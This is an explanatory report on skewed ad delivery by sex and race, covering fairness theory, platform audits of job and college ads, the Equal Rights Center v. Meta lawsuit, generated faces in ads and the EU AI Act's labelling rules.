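They use a definition called individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For any two people u and v,

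|pᵤ − pᵥ| ≤ D(u, v)

where pᵤ and pᵥ are their chances of getting an outcome, such as a bid from the employer, and D(u, v) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how different they are for the task in question. In words, two people's chances may differ by no more than the people themselves differ in ways relevant to the task. If they are equally qualified for a job, D is 0 for the job ad and their chances of seeing it must be equal. The same two people may differ greatly in their interest in household goods, so each task has its own D. A system that handles several tasks is fair only if it meets the condition for every one of them.

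Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, but Ana is much more likely to buy household goods. The employer bids for each of them half the time. The household-goods seller bids for Ana 80% of the time and for Ben 20% of the time, which is fair if their D for household goods is at least 0.6. Whenever both advertisers bid, the seller bids more and wins. The chance of seeing the job ad is then the chance that the seller does not bid, multiplied by the chance that the employer does:

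- Ana: (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.10
- Ben: (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.40

Both advertisers followed fair rules, but Ben is four times as likely as Ana to see the job ad.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks there are components that are fair separately but unfair when combined, except in trivial cases where everyone is either identical or completely different. Changing how the system picks a winner when both advertisers bid does not remove the problem. The theorem does not mean that every combination of fair components is unfair, but they expect the problem to be common in practice and cite Lambrecht and Tucker's field test as an example.

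Approving each part of an ad system separately therefore does not show that the whole system is fair. Separate checks can also reject a part that makes the system fairer. If the warehouse bid 10 for men and 12 for women, its ad would be worth 0.26 for women, enough to beat the cosmetics ad and reach both sexes. But an inspector who looked only at the bids would see unequal treatment.

Even a check of the whole system can miss a group that nobody thought to measure. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer that notices it is reaching too few women and raises its bids for them. It now outbids most rivals, but not the household-goods companies competing for new mothers. The total number of women who see the job ad may look right even though new mothers still rarely see it. The employer may be unable to detect this if the law prevents it from collecting data on who has children.

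The paper also proposes a remedy, in which the platform picks one advertiser at random, with the same odds for every user, and lets only that advertiser decide whether to show its ad. If the odds are even, Ana and Ben each see the job ad 25% of the time. But more ad space goes unused. The space shown to Ana would be empty 35% of the time instead of 10%, and a platform funded by advertising is unlikely to accept that. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2019), presents fair auctions that lose less of the ads' value.

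Individual fairness is also hard to apply because someone has to supply D, the measure of how similar people are for a given task. Dwork and Ilvento assume that D already exists for each task and call the need for it the main practical barrier. For a job ad, someone would have to decide how similar every pair of users is in their suitability for the job.

### A state agency's ads for small businesses

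An advertiser that learns of a skew can try to correct it by spending separately on ads shown to men and ads shown to women. Corpus and Koenecke tested this with an American state agency that was advertising a website for entrepreneurs, with information about taxes, grants and support services. Women owned 39% of American businesses in 2023. The agency did not want its advertising to widen the gap, and it wanted half of its audience to be women, in line with the state's population.

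An outside marketing company ran two campaigns on Google Search for the agency between April and November 2024. The campaigns had the same ads, search terms and average daily budget of $65, and differed only in the goal the company gave Google's automated bidding. The company set it to maximize clicks in one campaign and "conversions", meaning further clicks on useful links within the website, in the other.

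Google labels each user male, female or unknown, based on account settings or browsing behaviour. Among users labelled male or female, men received 55.0% of impressions in the clicks campaign, and the skew persisted throughout the 31 weeks of data. In the conversions campaign, men received 48.6%, and the balance moved back and forth from week to week. The two campaigns had identical ads and targeting but reached different audiences because of one setting that does not mention gender.

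Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause of this original skew, but they suspect it came from users' behaviour, since men clicked more often in the campaign that aimed for clicks. The effect of price appeared when they tried to correct the skew.

Their remedy was a budget split, which replaces one campaign with several, each with its own budget and target group. The simplest version has one campaign for men and one for women, but on Google this would exclude everyone whose gender is unknown. These users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, according to research that Corpus and Koenecke cite, and a government agency has good reason not to leave them out. Google does not let advertisers target only users of unknown gender, but they can exclude either men or women, which leaves the other sex and the users of unknown gender.

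For six weeks in early 2025, the researchers therefore alternated between two pairs of campaigns. In the first pair, one campaign targeted only women, and the other targeted men and users of unknown sex. In the second, one campaign targeted only men, and the other targeted women and users of unknown sex. Alternating the pairs kept the agency's campaigns from bidding against each other for the same people. Half of the budget went to each sex.

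| Targeting | Men's share of spending, clicks campaign | Men's share of impressions, clicks campaign | Men's share of impressions, conversions campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (original) | 56.3% | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| One sex plus unknown users | 53.2% | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| One sex only | 49.9% | 52.2% | 52.6% |

These shares leave out users whose sex was unknown. When the agency targeted men and women separately, it spent almost equally on each in the clicks campaign, but men still received 52.2% of impressions. By these figures, an impression among women cost about 10% more than one among men. An advertiser that wants an even audience would have to spend more on women and keep adjusting the amounts as prices change. In the conversions campaign, which had been nearly balanced before, splitting the spending equally created a skew towards men.

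Including users of unknown sex narrowed the price gap between men and women, but it gave the agency less control, because Google decided how much of each budget went to those users. Men's share of impressions in the clicks campaign fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The margin of error for that share ran from 53.3% to 56.1%, so the true change may have been zero. Corpus and Koenecke estimate that in a campaign as large as the original, including these users would bring the ads to about 400 more women, compared with over 4,000 if the campaigns targeted one sex at a time.

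Both versions cost more per impression than the original campaigns, and targeting one sex at a time cost more than also including unknown users. Corpus and Koenecke present their design as a middle ground, which fairly describes its cost, but the evidence that it reduces skew in who sees the ads is much weaker. The test was also short and took place at a different time of year from the original campaigns, so other changes in the market may have affected the comparison.

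In another setting, Imana and colleagues found budget splitting cheaper than Meta's own correction system. But an employer cannot use it openly. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to show their careers ad to men and women separately, Facebook rejected it under a policy against excluding either sex from job ads. A policy meant to prevent discrimination therefore blocked an attempt to correct an imbalance.

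### Responsibility without intent

No one in the warehouse example chose to hide the job from women. The employer asked to reach both men and women, the cosmetics company lawfully sought female customers, and the platform applied the same auction rule to everyone.

No one could tell from the skew alone whether an advertiser had intended it. Dwork and Ilvento imagine an employer that wants men for a technical job and heavily advertises a second, less attractive job for which many women qualify. The second ad crowds out the first on women's screens. Each ad looks acceptable, and the result looks like an accident of the market. A regulator that waits for proof of intent would therefore miss deliberate skews as well as accidental ones.

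The cosmetics company could not have seen or fixed the problem, because it does not know which ads it displaces. The employer could have bid more, but it may not have known that it needed to. At the time of the field test, Facebook showed advertisers an average suggested bid for their whole audience, and Lambrecht and Tucker had to query each group separately to find that the suggested bids differed. Facebook later changed its reporting so that advertisers could no longer collect such precise data. *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination* (2019) simulates a way for advertisers to even out their own audiences, but it assumes that they learn each viewer's gender before they bid.

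The platform is in a much better position because it runs the auction, usually places the bids, and can change the rule. Celis and colleagues propose adding a fixed adjustment to an advertiser's bids for each group, large enough to bring its audience within set limits. In the warehouse example, adding 0.04 to the job ad's value for women would raise it to 0.26, just enough to beat the cosmetics ad. In simulations with bidding data from Yahoo, their method evened out each advertiser's audience and cost the platform less than 5% of its revenue.

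That estimate assumes advertisers' bids stay the same. Advertisers could respond to the new rule by spending differently, a possibility that *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?* examines in theory. The adjustment also makes the cosmetics company lose customers it was willing to pay for. But a platform that earns money from every auction and can correct the skew at modest cost has a weak case for blaming the result on the market alone.

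The state agency's case is less one-sided. Google's software chose the audience, but the agency's contractor chose the goal of maximizing clicks, and the agency was free to target by gender because its ads were not for jobs, housing or credit. But the contractor owned the campaign data and supplied it only on request, which delayed checks for skew. The agency has since listed the data it will require from future contractors.

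## Job and college ads: separating bias from qualifications and interest

The 2019 Facebook experiments found some of their widest gaps between job ads for different occupations, and differences in qualifications or interest might explain those gaps without any bias. A lumber company wants people who have done similar work, and most of them are probably men. An algorithm that selected only for relevant experience would send the company's ad mainly to men, as a competent recruiter might. Similarly, if more women than men want to work as supermarket cashiers, a mostly female audience may simply be the people most likely to want the job.

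The difference between being qualified for a job and being interested in it matters in US law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, restricts job ads that prefer one sex or race, but it makes an exception for "bona fide occupational qualifications". *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* explains these as requirements necessary for doing the job. It is unclear whether Title VII covers ad platforms. If it does, a platform could argue that a skewed audience only reflects who is qualified. But a higher click rate among men is not a qualification, so a skew that came from clicks would need another justification.

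### One kind of job, two employers

In that 2021 paper, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann devised a way to control for qualifications. They ran paired ads for the same kind of work at employers whose existing workforces differed. Delivering pizza for Domino's takes much the same skills as delivering groceries for Instacart, so the share of women among the qualified people in an audience is the same for both ads. If the Instacart ad reaches proportionally more women, qualifications cannot be the reason.

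| Job | Employer or industry with more men | Employer or industry with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: over 50% of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: perhaps 14% of technical staff are women | Netflix: 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: 17.9% of sales staff at car dealerships are women | Reeds Jewelers: 62% of sales staff at jewellery stores are women |

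Some of these figures are rough. The Domino's figure comes from a pay report on British stores, although the advertised job was in North Carolina. But the researchers used the figures only to choose the pairs and predict the direction of any skew. The test itself depends on the two jobs in each pair having the same requirements. This is least certain for the sales jobs, since a car dealer may value knowledge of cars and a jeweller knowledge of jewellery.

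The team ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn in February 2021. Each run used a different list of roughly 800,000 to 950,000 North Carolina voters, about 12% of whom LinkedIn could match to an account. The ads had gender-neutral text and pictures, such as a company logo, and linked to real vacancies. Each had a budget of $50 and ran for up to a day. The team set the goal to "conversion", which makes the platform look for people likely to act on the ad, for example by applying.

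Facebook reports the gender of the people an ad reaches, but LinkedIn reports only their county. To infer gender from county, the researchers filled their lists with men from half of the state's counties and women from the other half, much as the 2019 team had used location to infer race.

The researchers compared the share of women in the two audiences with the same Z formula as in 2019, but counted a difference as real if Z exceeded 1.96. Chance produces a gap that large, in one direction or the other, about once in 20 comparisons. In one LinkedIn run, they could infer gender for 490 impressions of the Nvidia ad and 512 of the Netflix ad. Women received 258 of the Nvidia impressions (52.7%) and 272 of the Netflix impressions (53.1%), so Z is only about 0.15.

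### Facebook and LinkedIn compared

On Facebook, all nine runs showed a significant skew. The Domino's ad reached a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, and the Netflix ad reached a larger share of women than the Nvidia ad. In the sales runs, the Z-statistic was at least 11.

On LinkedIn, only one of the nine runs crossed the threshold. It was a sales run with a Z of at most 2.15, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the skew went in the expected direction. This is weak evidence of skew, because a platform with no skew would still cross the threshold at least once in nine tests about 37% of the time.

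The LinkedIn evidence is weaker than the Facebook evidence. Many ads in the study received several thousand impressions, but the LinkedIn sales ads received only 349 to 521. LinkedIn also hides the location of viewers in counties where two or fewer people saw an ad, which removed 31% to 44% of impressions in the runs the paper breaks down. With the impressions that remained, a gap had to reach roughly six to eight percentage points to be significant. The test therefore rules out a large skew on LinkedIn but not a modest one.

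Still, the same pairs of jobs produced a clear skew on one platform and no clear skew on the other, so advertising these jobs online does not inevitably lead to a large skew. The difference also suggests that the method does not find skew everywhere it is used.

The 2019 study did not test whether its job ads would have reached more balanced audiences if the advertiser had asked for views instead of clicks. The 2021 team tested this by repeating its own Facebook runs with the "reach" goal, under which the platform tries to show an ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine runs still showed a significant skew.

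An employer that asks Facebook for applicants has arguably asked it to favour people who tend to respond, and Facebook could blame the resulting skew on that request. An employer that asks for reach has made no such request, so the researchers attribute the skew that remains to the platform.

The audit covered only three pairs of jobs, and its results describe Facebook as it was in 2021. Imana and colleagues report that Meta has since extended its system for correcting skew to job ads. But for these pairs, the results contradict the claim that Facebook was only finding qualified people.

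### For-profit and public colleges

In their 2024 audit, the same three researchers adapted the design to race and higher education. American for-profit colleges have a history of aiming their advertising at racial minorities. In 2022, Black students made up 25% of their students, compared with 14% at public colleges. Imana and colleagues suspected that an algorithm trained on past behaviour would have learned this pattern and would repeat it when delivering new ads.

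The researchers looked for colleges that offered similar opportunities. All six offered part-time degrees online, so where a student lived mattered less. Five admitted at least 73% of applicants and the sixth, Monroe College, admitted 49%, so few people in the audience would have been qualified for only one college in a pair.

| For-profit college | Black share of students | Public university | Black share of students |
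|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

The ads showed a logo or a campus picture, with no faces, and their headlines were identical except for the college's name. Each audience had 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina. The researchers inferred race from location and ran each pair of ads twice, swapping the regions the second time. At least 1,500 people saw each ad. Because the researchers had predicted the direction of the skew, they used a one-sided test with a threshold of 1.64.

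In all six runs, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users than the public university's ad. The difference was significant in five. The exception was one of the two runs for American InterContinental, whose student body differs least from that of its public partner.

The team then replaced its plain ads with ones the colleges had used. The for-profit colleges' ads showed Black students more often than white students, and the public universities' ads did the reverse, so the team chose a typical ad from each school. With these ads, the skew was significant for all three pairs. In one comparison between Strayer and Colorado State, the gap was 7 percentage points with the plain ads and 11 with the real ones. The 11-point gap combines the effects of the colleges' choice of pictures and the platform's response to them, so the plain ads are the better test of what the platform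 does by itself.

These gaps are much smaller than those between lumber and supermarket ads. A 7-point gap means that for every 1,000 people who see each ad, about 70 more of the for-profit college's viewers are Black. But the two ads had neutral content and targeting, and offered similar degrees in almost the same words.

### When seeing more of an ad is the harm

A college ad can harm the people who see it, whereas women in the warehouse example lose out because they do not see the job ad. Imana and colleagues cite research in which students at for-profit colleges defaulted on their loans more often, earned less and were less likely to have a job than comparable students elsewhere. The risk of heavy debt is particularly high for Black students. An ad also takes up a space that another college could have used, so a Black user may see an offer from a for-profit college instead of a better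 one.

These averages do not show that any particular college is a bad choice, so the researchers also tested DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three large private universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny. They paired each with one of the same public universities and used the universities' own ads. In one run, 52% of the people who saw DeVry's ad were Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. In all three pairs, Black users made up a larger share of the private university's ad audience, and the difference was significant in two.

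College ads complicate any rule that judges an ad system by its downstream effect. A regulator that counted every showing of a college ad as a benefit would conclude that the platform had favoured Black users. To interpret the figures correctly, the regulator has to know what the ad offers and what tends to happen to people who accept. The audit measured only exposure, so it does not show how many people enrolled because of these ads.

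### Interest among the equally qualified

Neither audit rules out a difference in interest. A woman who could deliver pizza or groceries equally well may prefer to work for Instacart, perhaps because her friends do. A Black user may recognize Strayer's name but not Fort Hays State's. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with a college's brand could make its ad more relevant to some people, and tried to limit this by avoiding elite colleges and advertising to people with no particular tie to the colleges advertised. Meta can still reply that it shows people the ads most relevant to them and that any discrepancies even out at scale, which is its position according to Brody (2025) in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case…*.

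Men and women sometimes respond differently to the same ad, but ad delivery does not always follow those differences, and it did not in Lambrecht and Tucker's field test. In the state agency's conversions campaign on Google, women who clicked were slightly more likely than men who clicked to go on to a useful link. Software that followed engagement should have favoured women, but Corpus and Koenecke found no consistent skew towards them.

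Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, examined what happens when the difference in interest is real and the platform measures it perfectly. They simulated a platform that knows each person's exact chance of clicking on an ad for something valuable, such as a job. The platform shows the ad whenever

a × p > b

where p is the person's chance of clicking, a is what the platform earns from a click, and b is what it would gain by using the space for something else. In the scenario with unequal click rates, a is 1 and b is 0.03, so everyone whose chance of clicking exceeds 3% sees the ad. Most people have almost no chance of clicking and a few have a high one. In the most unequal version, men's average chance is 4.8% and women's is 0.5%. The model's equations then give these results:

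| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that sees the ad | 16% | 1.7% |
| Share of would-be clickers who see it | 97% | 97% |
| Click rate among those who see it | 29% | 28% |

Men are about nine times as likely as women to see the ad. Yet the platform could truthfully report that it had reached nearly everyone of either sex who would have clicked, and that the men and women it reached were about equally interested.

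Each row of the table corresponds to a recognized definition of fairness. Statistical parity requires that an equal share of each group see the ad. Equality of opportunity, as the simulation uses the term, requires that, among people who would click on the ad, an equal share of each group see it. Predictive parity requires that the people who see the ad click on it at the same rate in each group. When groups differ in how likely they are to click, a platform generally cannot satisfy all three definitions at once.

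The choice of fairness standard also affects how much the platform loses. In this version of the simulation, statistical parity reduced the platform's gain from the ad spaces for which the job ad competed by about 4%, while predictive parity reduced it by about 0.01%. A platform that defends itself by pointing to users' interests is therefore asking for a standard that its system already comes close to meeting.

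That click-based standard is hard to defend for job ads because it gives little weight to a qualified woman who rarely clicks on ads, even though she may need work as much as anyone else. In the 2021 audit, equality of opportunity instead means that equally qualified men and women see an ad at equal rates, a definition that includes her.

Earlier advertising may also partly shape the interest that a platform measures. If for-profit colleges spent years aiming their ads at Black users, those users had more chances to click on such ads, and an algorithm can treat the clicks as a preference. Imana and colleagues point to a Facebook patent application that describes judging ads partly by how similar users have responded. Under such a system, clicks by other Black users could raise the predicted response of a Black user who has never looked at a for-profit college. The researchers had no access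 to the predictions, so this explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Meta can check it.

The US Supreme Court rejected a similar appeal to average demand in two cases about racial segregation on trains. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1941), it held that the comparative volume of traffic could not justify denying a passenger equal treatment. In *Henderson v. United States* (1950), it held that a railroad could not justify refusing a passenger service by showing that "on the average, persons like him are served". Brody argues that the same reasoning applies to algorithms that steer opportunities by race or sex.

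The comparison is limited because both cases concerned an old transport law and railways that openly separated passengers by race. Meta could reply that it predicts what each individual wants from that person's own behaviour. The argument is strongest against predictions based on what similar people have done, and weaker against those based on a user's own searches for a college. Brody is also not neutral, having formerly led the legal team that developed a lawsuit against Meta over its college ads.

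### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organization in Washington, D.C., filed that lawsuit in the city's Superior Court on February 11, 2025. The center's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta disproportionately steers for-profit college ads to Black people and public college ads to white people, the same pattern the 2024 audit found.

The center makes two claims, both under the District's consumer protection law. One is that Meta denies Black users the "full and equal enjoyment" of its personalized ad service, in violation of the D.C. Human Rights Act. A business that violates that act in dealing with a consumer can also violate the consumer law. The center alleges that the practice harms Black users by depriving them of valuable information about public colleges and by stigmatizing them as less able students.

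The lawsuit's other claim is deception. Meta tells users that it matches them with relevant and valuable ads, which is also its main defence of its delivery system. The center alleges that this statement is misleading because the system chooses education ads partly by race.

Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia denied Meta's request to dismiss the case on July 24, 2025. The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* rejected each of the company's arguments, including that the center had not identified specific consumers who could have sued. The judge found it enough that the center was acting for Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District.

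Meta also argued that the center had not adequately alleged intentional discrimination or an unjustified disparate impact. The judge replied that the complaint linked a specific practice, the use of the delivery algorithm, to a specific disparity in who sees which ads. Because a court must assume at this stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, the order does not establish that Meta discriminated. It also does not consider whether the ads' relevance to users, including users' interest in them, could justify the disparity.

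The ruling on Section 230, the immunity that Facebook had already claimed for its ad business, may matter most beyond this case. Meta argued that the center was trying to hold it responsible for ads that colleges had written. The judge held that the immunity covers only harms that originate in content written by others, and that the alleged harm originates in Meta's steering of the ads, even though there would be nothing to steer without them. The claim could therefore proceed without any objection to the ads' words or pictures.

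A single trial judge made this decision, following a colleague's 2024 ruling in another case against Meta. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts took a similar view in a lawsuit that accuses Instagram of causing addiction in young people. It held that Section 230 did not block claims about the platform's design, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026).

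The judge ordered Meta to answer the complaint by August 14, 2025. In November 2025, Brody described the case as pending. As of early December 2026, the July 2025 order appears to be the latest published ruling, and no court is known to have decided whether Meta's delivery of college ads broke the law.

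## Computer-generated faces in ads, and what labelling rules catch

Earlier audits did not establish how much the person pictured in an ad affects who sees it. The real college ads that Imana and colleagues ran differed in more than the students' faces, and the results from the job ads that Ali and colleagues ran in 2019 were inconclusive.

In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) used software-generated faces to isolate the effect of the face. They spent over $2,800 on Facebook ads that differed only in their pictures.

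### Faces that differ in one respect

The team began with 100 stock photographs, balanced by the age, sex and race of the person pictured. Stock photos also differ in clothing, lighting, pose, expression and background. If a photo of a Black man and a photo of a white man reach different audiences, the cause could be something other than race, such as a hard hat or a sunny street in one of the photos.

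To remove these differences, the researchers used StyleGAN 2, a neural network that turns a list of 512 numbers into a portrait of a person who does not exist. They generated portraits from 50,000 random lists and saved the network's internal values for each one, which came to 9,216 numbers (18 layers of 512). Deepface, a face-analysis program, then estimated the age, sex and race of each face.

The next step was to find out which internal values tended to rise or fall with each trait. The researchers did this with regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity changes with others. The result was a direction for each trait, which they could use to edit any portrait:

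new values = old values + k × direction

Here k is the size of the change. Moving along the age direction makes the face look older but barely changes the clothes, background and head position. The team made 20 versions of each of five starting portraits, covering five ages, two sexes and two races.

This method controls for other differences between images better than stock photography does, but not perfectly. Making a face look female also tended to give it a broader smile. Kaplan and colleagues write of "implied" identity because a "Black" or "female" face here is only one that Deepface would label that way.

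### Who saw the faces

The ads promoted a career guide for project managers. They had the same text, link, budget and click objective, and ran for 24 hours. The target audience contained equal numbers of Black and white voters, and of men and women, within each age group.

To measure race, the team adapted the 2019 study's location method, using Florida and North Carolina instead of regions within one state. Fewer than 1% of showings fell outside the two states, a much smaller share than fell outside the regions in the 2019 study.

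The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in an ad's audience when one trait of the person pictured changes and the others stay the same. Both campaigns targeted people aged about 45 or under.

| Change in the person pictured | What changes in the audience | Stock photos | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| White to Black | Share of Black users | +25 | +23 |
| Male to female | Share of women | +8 | +14 |
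| Adult to child | Share of women | +13 | +16 |
| Adult to child | Share aged 35 or over | −9 | −9 |

Ads with generated faces of Black adults reached an audience that was 81% Black on average, compared with 50% for ads with generated faces of white adults.

The two campaigns ran four weeks apart, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the effect of race was about as large with the generated faces as with the stock photos, which suggests that clothing and scenery did not cause it. The effect of sex is harder to interpret because of the smiles.

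When Kaplan and colleagues ran the stock photos without an age limit, Facebook did not simply show people faces like their own. Pictures of women reached no larger a share of women than pictures of men did, and pictures of teenage girls reached an audience that was 57% male. The researchers trace this partly to men over 55, who received a disproportionate number of the ads showing younger women. The prediction behind this may have been accurate, but a company offering career advice would probably not have wanted its ads delivered this way.

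Poverty might also explain part of the racial effect, since Black Americans are more likely to live in poor areas. The researchers tested this by matching their Black and white audiences on the poverty rate of their ZIP codes. Facebook initially rejected over 95% of these ads, although it had accepted the same pictures before. The final analysis used only 24 pictures. A picture of a Black person still raised the share of Black users by 8 percentage points. Without matching, the increase was 18 points, but the smaller sample and different date make the two results hard to compare.

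### The same faces in job ads

The career-guide ads showed little besides a face. For a more realistic test, the team pasted its generated adult faces onto background pictures for the eleven occupations in the 2019 study. It made four versions for each occupation, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman.

The lumber ad's audience was 55% Black when the ad showed a Black man and 28% Black when it showed a white man. Each version of a job ad appeared about 500 times on average, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 27-point gap.

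The lumber ad was an extreme case. Across all the occupations, a Black face raised the share of Black users by 14 points when the person pictured was a woman and 7 points when it was a man. The type of job also had a large effect, as in 2019.

The apparent sex of the face made no measurable difference to the share of women who saw the job ads, so an employer could not count on a picture of a woman to reach more women. A picture of a Black worker was more likely to help an employer reach Black candidates, and Kaplan and colleagues note that employers may use pictures for this purpose because they cannot target by race. For the same reason, an employer that uses a white man's picture by default is likely to reach fewer Black candidates.

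These ads ran in May 2022, and Meta's later correction system for job ads may have reduced the effect.

### One picture on a noticeboard and in an auction

Suppose the lumber company also prints its two pictures as posters and puts each on a noticeboard that 1,000 people pass, 400 of them Black. Each poster is seen by 400 Black people, whichever face it shows. On Facebook, 1,000 showings reach 550 Black people with one picture and 280 with the other, if each showing goes to a different person.

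A poster's picture can still affect who applies. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research in which job ads showing more diverse people attracted more interest from minority candidates without putting others off. As a hypothetical example, 4% of Black viewers might apply when the picture shows a Black man and 3% when it shows a white man.

| | Black man pictured | White man pictured |
|---|---|---|
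| Black applicants from the noticeboard | 400 × 4% = 16 | 400 × 3% = 12 |
| Black applicants from Facebook | 550 × 4% = 22 | 280 × 3% = about 8 |

The choice of picture reduces the number of Black applicants by four on the noticeboard and by about 14 on Facebook, because on Facebook the picture influences who sees the ad as well as how they respond to it.

The image file is the same in both places. An inspector who examined it would learn that it was a picture, that software had made it, and that it contained nothing offensive. To judge how much it would affect access to the job, the inspector would also need to know where the company was going to use it.

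### When the platform makes the ad

People chose the faces in these experiments, but advertisers can now leave that choice to software, often the platform's own. In October 2023, Meta introduced tools that generate images and text for advertisers, according to *To generate ad revenue, Meta has a new job for its AI* (Sternlicht, 2023). Google has similar products, and PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, calls Google the largest supplier of generative advertising tools.

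Fast Company Middle East, drawing on an interview with Meta vice-president Matt Steiner, describes Meta's effort to automate every part of advertising, from making the ad to targeting it and measuring the results. Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Meta plans, by the end of 2026, to let advertisers supply only a product image or web address and a budget, with its AI doing the rest. Meta's assistant for advertisers, which it was extending in 2026, already covers most of what advertisers used to do by hand.

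The warehouse recruiter may ask for "a friendly worker in a warehouse" without mentioning race, sex or age, but the person in the generated image will still appear to have a particular race, sex and age. If delivery still responds to faces as it did in 2022, those traits affect who sees the job, and the recruiter may never realize that there was a choice to make.

Automation could also reinforce a skew in ad delivery. Suppose Meta's software tries several faces, finds that a young white man's face gets the most clicks, and generates more ads like that one. If those ads then reach more young white men, their clicks will seem to confirm the choice. Kaplan and colleagues did not test for this feedback loop. They generated the faces in their ads with a research model, and no software revised the ads in response to clicks.

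### What Article 50 requires

One set of EU rules, Article 50 of the AI Act, does start from output type. It has applied since 2 August 2026 and sets duties for companies that make or use AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text. It also covers chatbots and systems that read people's emotions or sort them by physical traits. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning.

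Two of the duties could apply to a generated face in a job ad. One falls on the provider, the company that offers the image generator under its own name. It must mark every generated image in a way software can read, such as with a watermark, and provide a way to detect the mark. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

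The other duty requires the deployer, the organization that uses the generator in its work, to tell viewers when an image is a deep fake. The Commission interprets this term to include realistic images of people who do not exist, if viewers would mistake them for authentic ones. A realistic generated "employee" in a job ad would probably qualify. The employer would then need a visible label, because the hidden mark is not enough.

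A recruiter who lets an automated assistant make the picture probably still counts as the deployer. In the Commission's view, the deployer is whoever decides to use the system and for what purpose, even if they have no technical control over it. But an employer who commissions an agency and has no say in whether it uses AI is not the deployer.

Breaking either rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

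Applied to the warehouse campaign, the guidelines give roughly these results:

| Output | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| Generated picture of a realistic worker | Hidden mark, and probably a visible label |
| Generated ad text | Hidden mark, unless very short; usually no visible label |
| Ordinary stock photograph | None |
| Stored summary of a user's behaviour | None, because only machines read it |
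| Estimated action rate | None, because it is a short number that only machines read |
| Choice of the winning ad | None, because it selects existing content |

The last row follows from the Commission's statement that the marking duty does not cover recommender systems that "only select or rank existing content". The guidelines also list recommender systems among those that do not interact directly with people, so the duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine does not apply either. A platform that only distributes other people's AI-generated content is not a deployer of the system that made it. Article 50 would therefore impose a duty on Meta for its image generator but not for its ad auction.

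If the two lumber ads had run in the EU under these rules, both would have needed the same hidden mark and probably the same visible label. With the mark and label in place, the ads would have complied fully with Article 50, even if one had reached an audience that was 55% Black and the other an audience that was 28% Black. Two stock photographs would have needed neither, although in the career-guide ads the race of the person pictured affected delivery about as much in photographs as in generated images.

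A label does not make an ad lawful, however. The Commission states that a system can comply with Article 50 and still break other parts of the AI Act, or fall into the Act's high-risk category. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to explain the main factors their recommender systems use.

### The case for rules about outputs

Article 50 is meant to reduce deception, impersonation, fraud and similar harms, and examining content is often the right way to address them. It would therefore be unfair to criticize the article for failing to correct ad delivery.

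Deception, by contrast, can happen on a noticeboard just as it can on Instagram. In either place, a job-seeker might see a picture of a cheerful warehouse worker and believe that she works there, although she does not exist. Delivery affects how many people make this mistake, and which people, but the picture creates the false impression, so a label on it addresses the harm in both places.

A rule about outputs is also easier to check. An inspector can generate a thousand images with the system and count how many carry a mark that the detection tool recognizes. The inspector can do this before the system is released to the public, and needs no data about people. Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, had to buy hundreds of ads on a live platform and infer race from voter records. They could measure the skew only after the platform had shown the ads to some people and not others.

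Responsibility for labelling is also clearer than responsibility for skewed ad delivery. The company that offers the generator must make sure its images carry the mark, whoever uses them and for whatever purpose, so it does not need to predict whether an image will end up on a poster or in an ad auction. Skewed delivery may be caused by the picture, the platform's prediction or a rival's bid.

A label would not fix the problem with some content, such as sexually explicit images of people generated without their consent. The AI Act bans systems that generate such images, and companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky. That is more than twice the maximum fine for a missing mark.

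Companies have been fairly willing to accept marking and labelling. By the end of July 2026, about 190 organizations, including Google and Meta, had signed a voluntary code on how to comply with the labelling rules, according to the European Commission. Meta had announced its approach to labelling AI-generated content in February 2024 (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). These commitments may be easier to accept because they don't affect the companies' ad auctions.

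Output rules have weaknesses even against deception. The law requires marks to survive editing and deliberate attack only as far as is technically feasible. Labels may also lose their effect if they appear everywhere. PPC Land reports that Meta has warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people". Meta has a commercial interest in fewer labels, but the concern is reasonable when so many ads contain something AI has made or altered.

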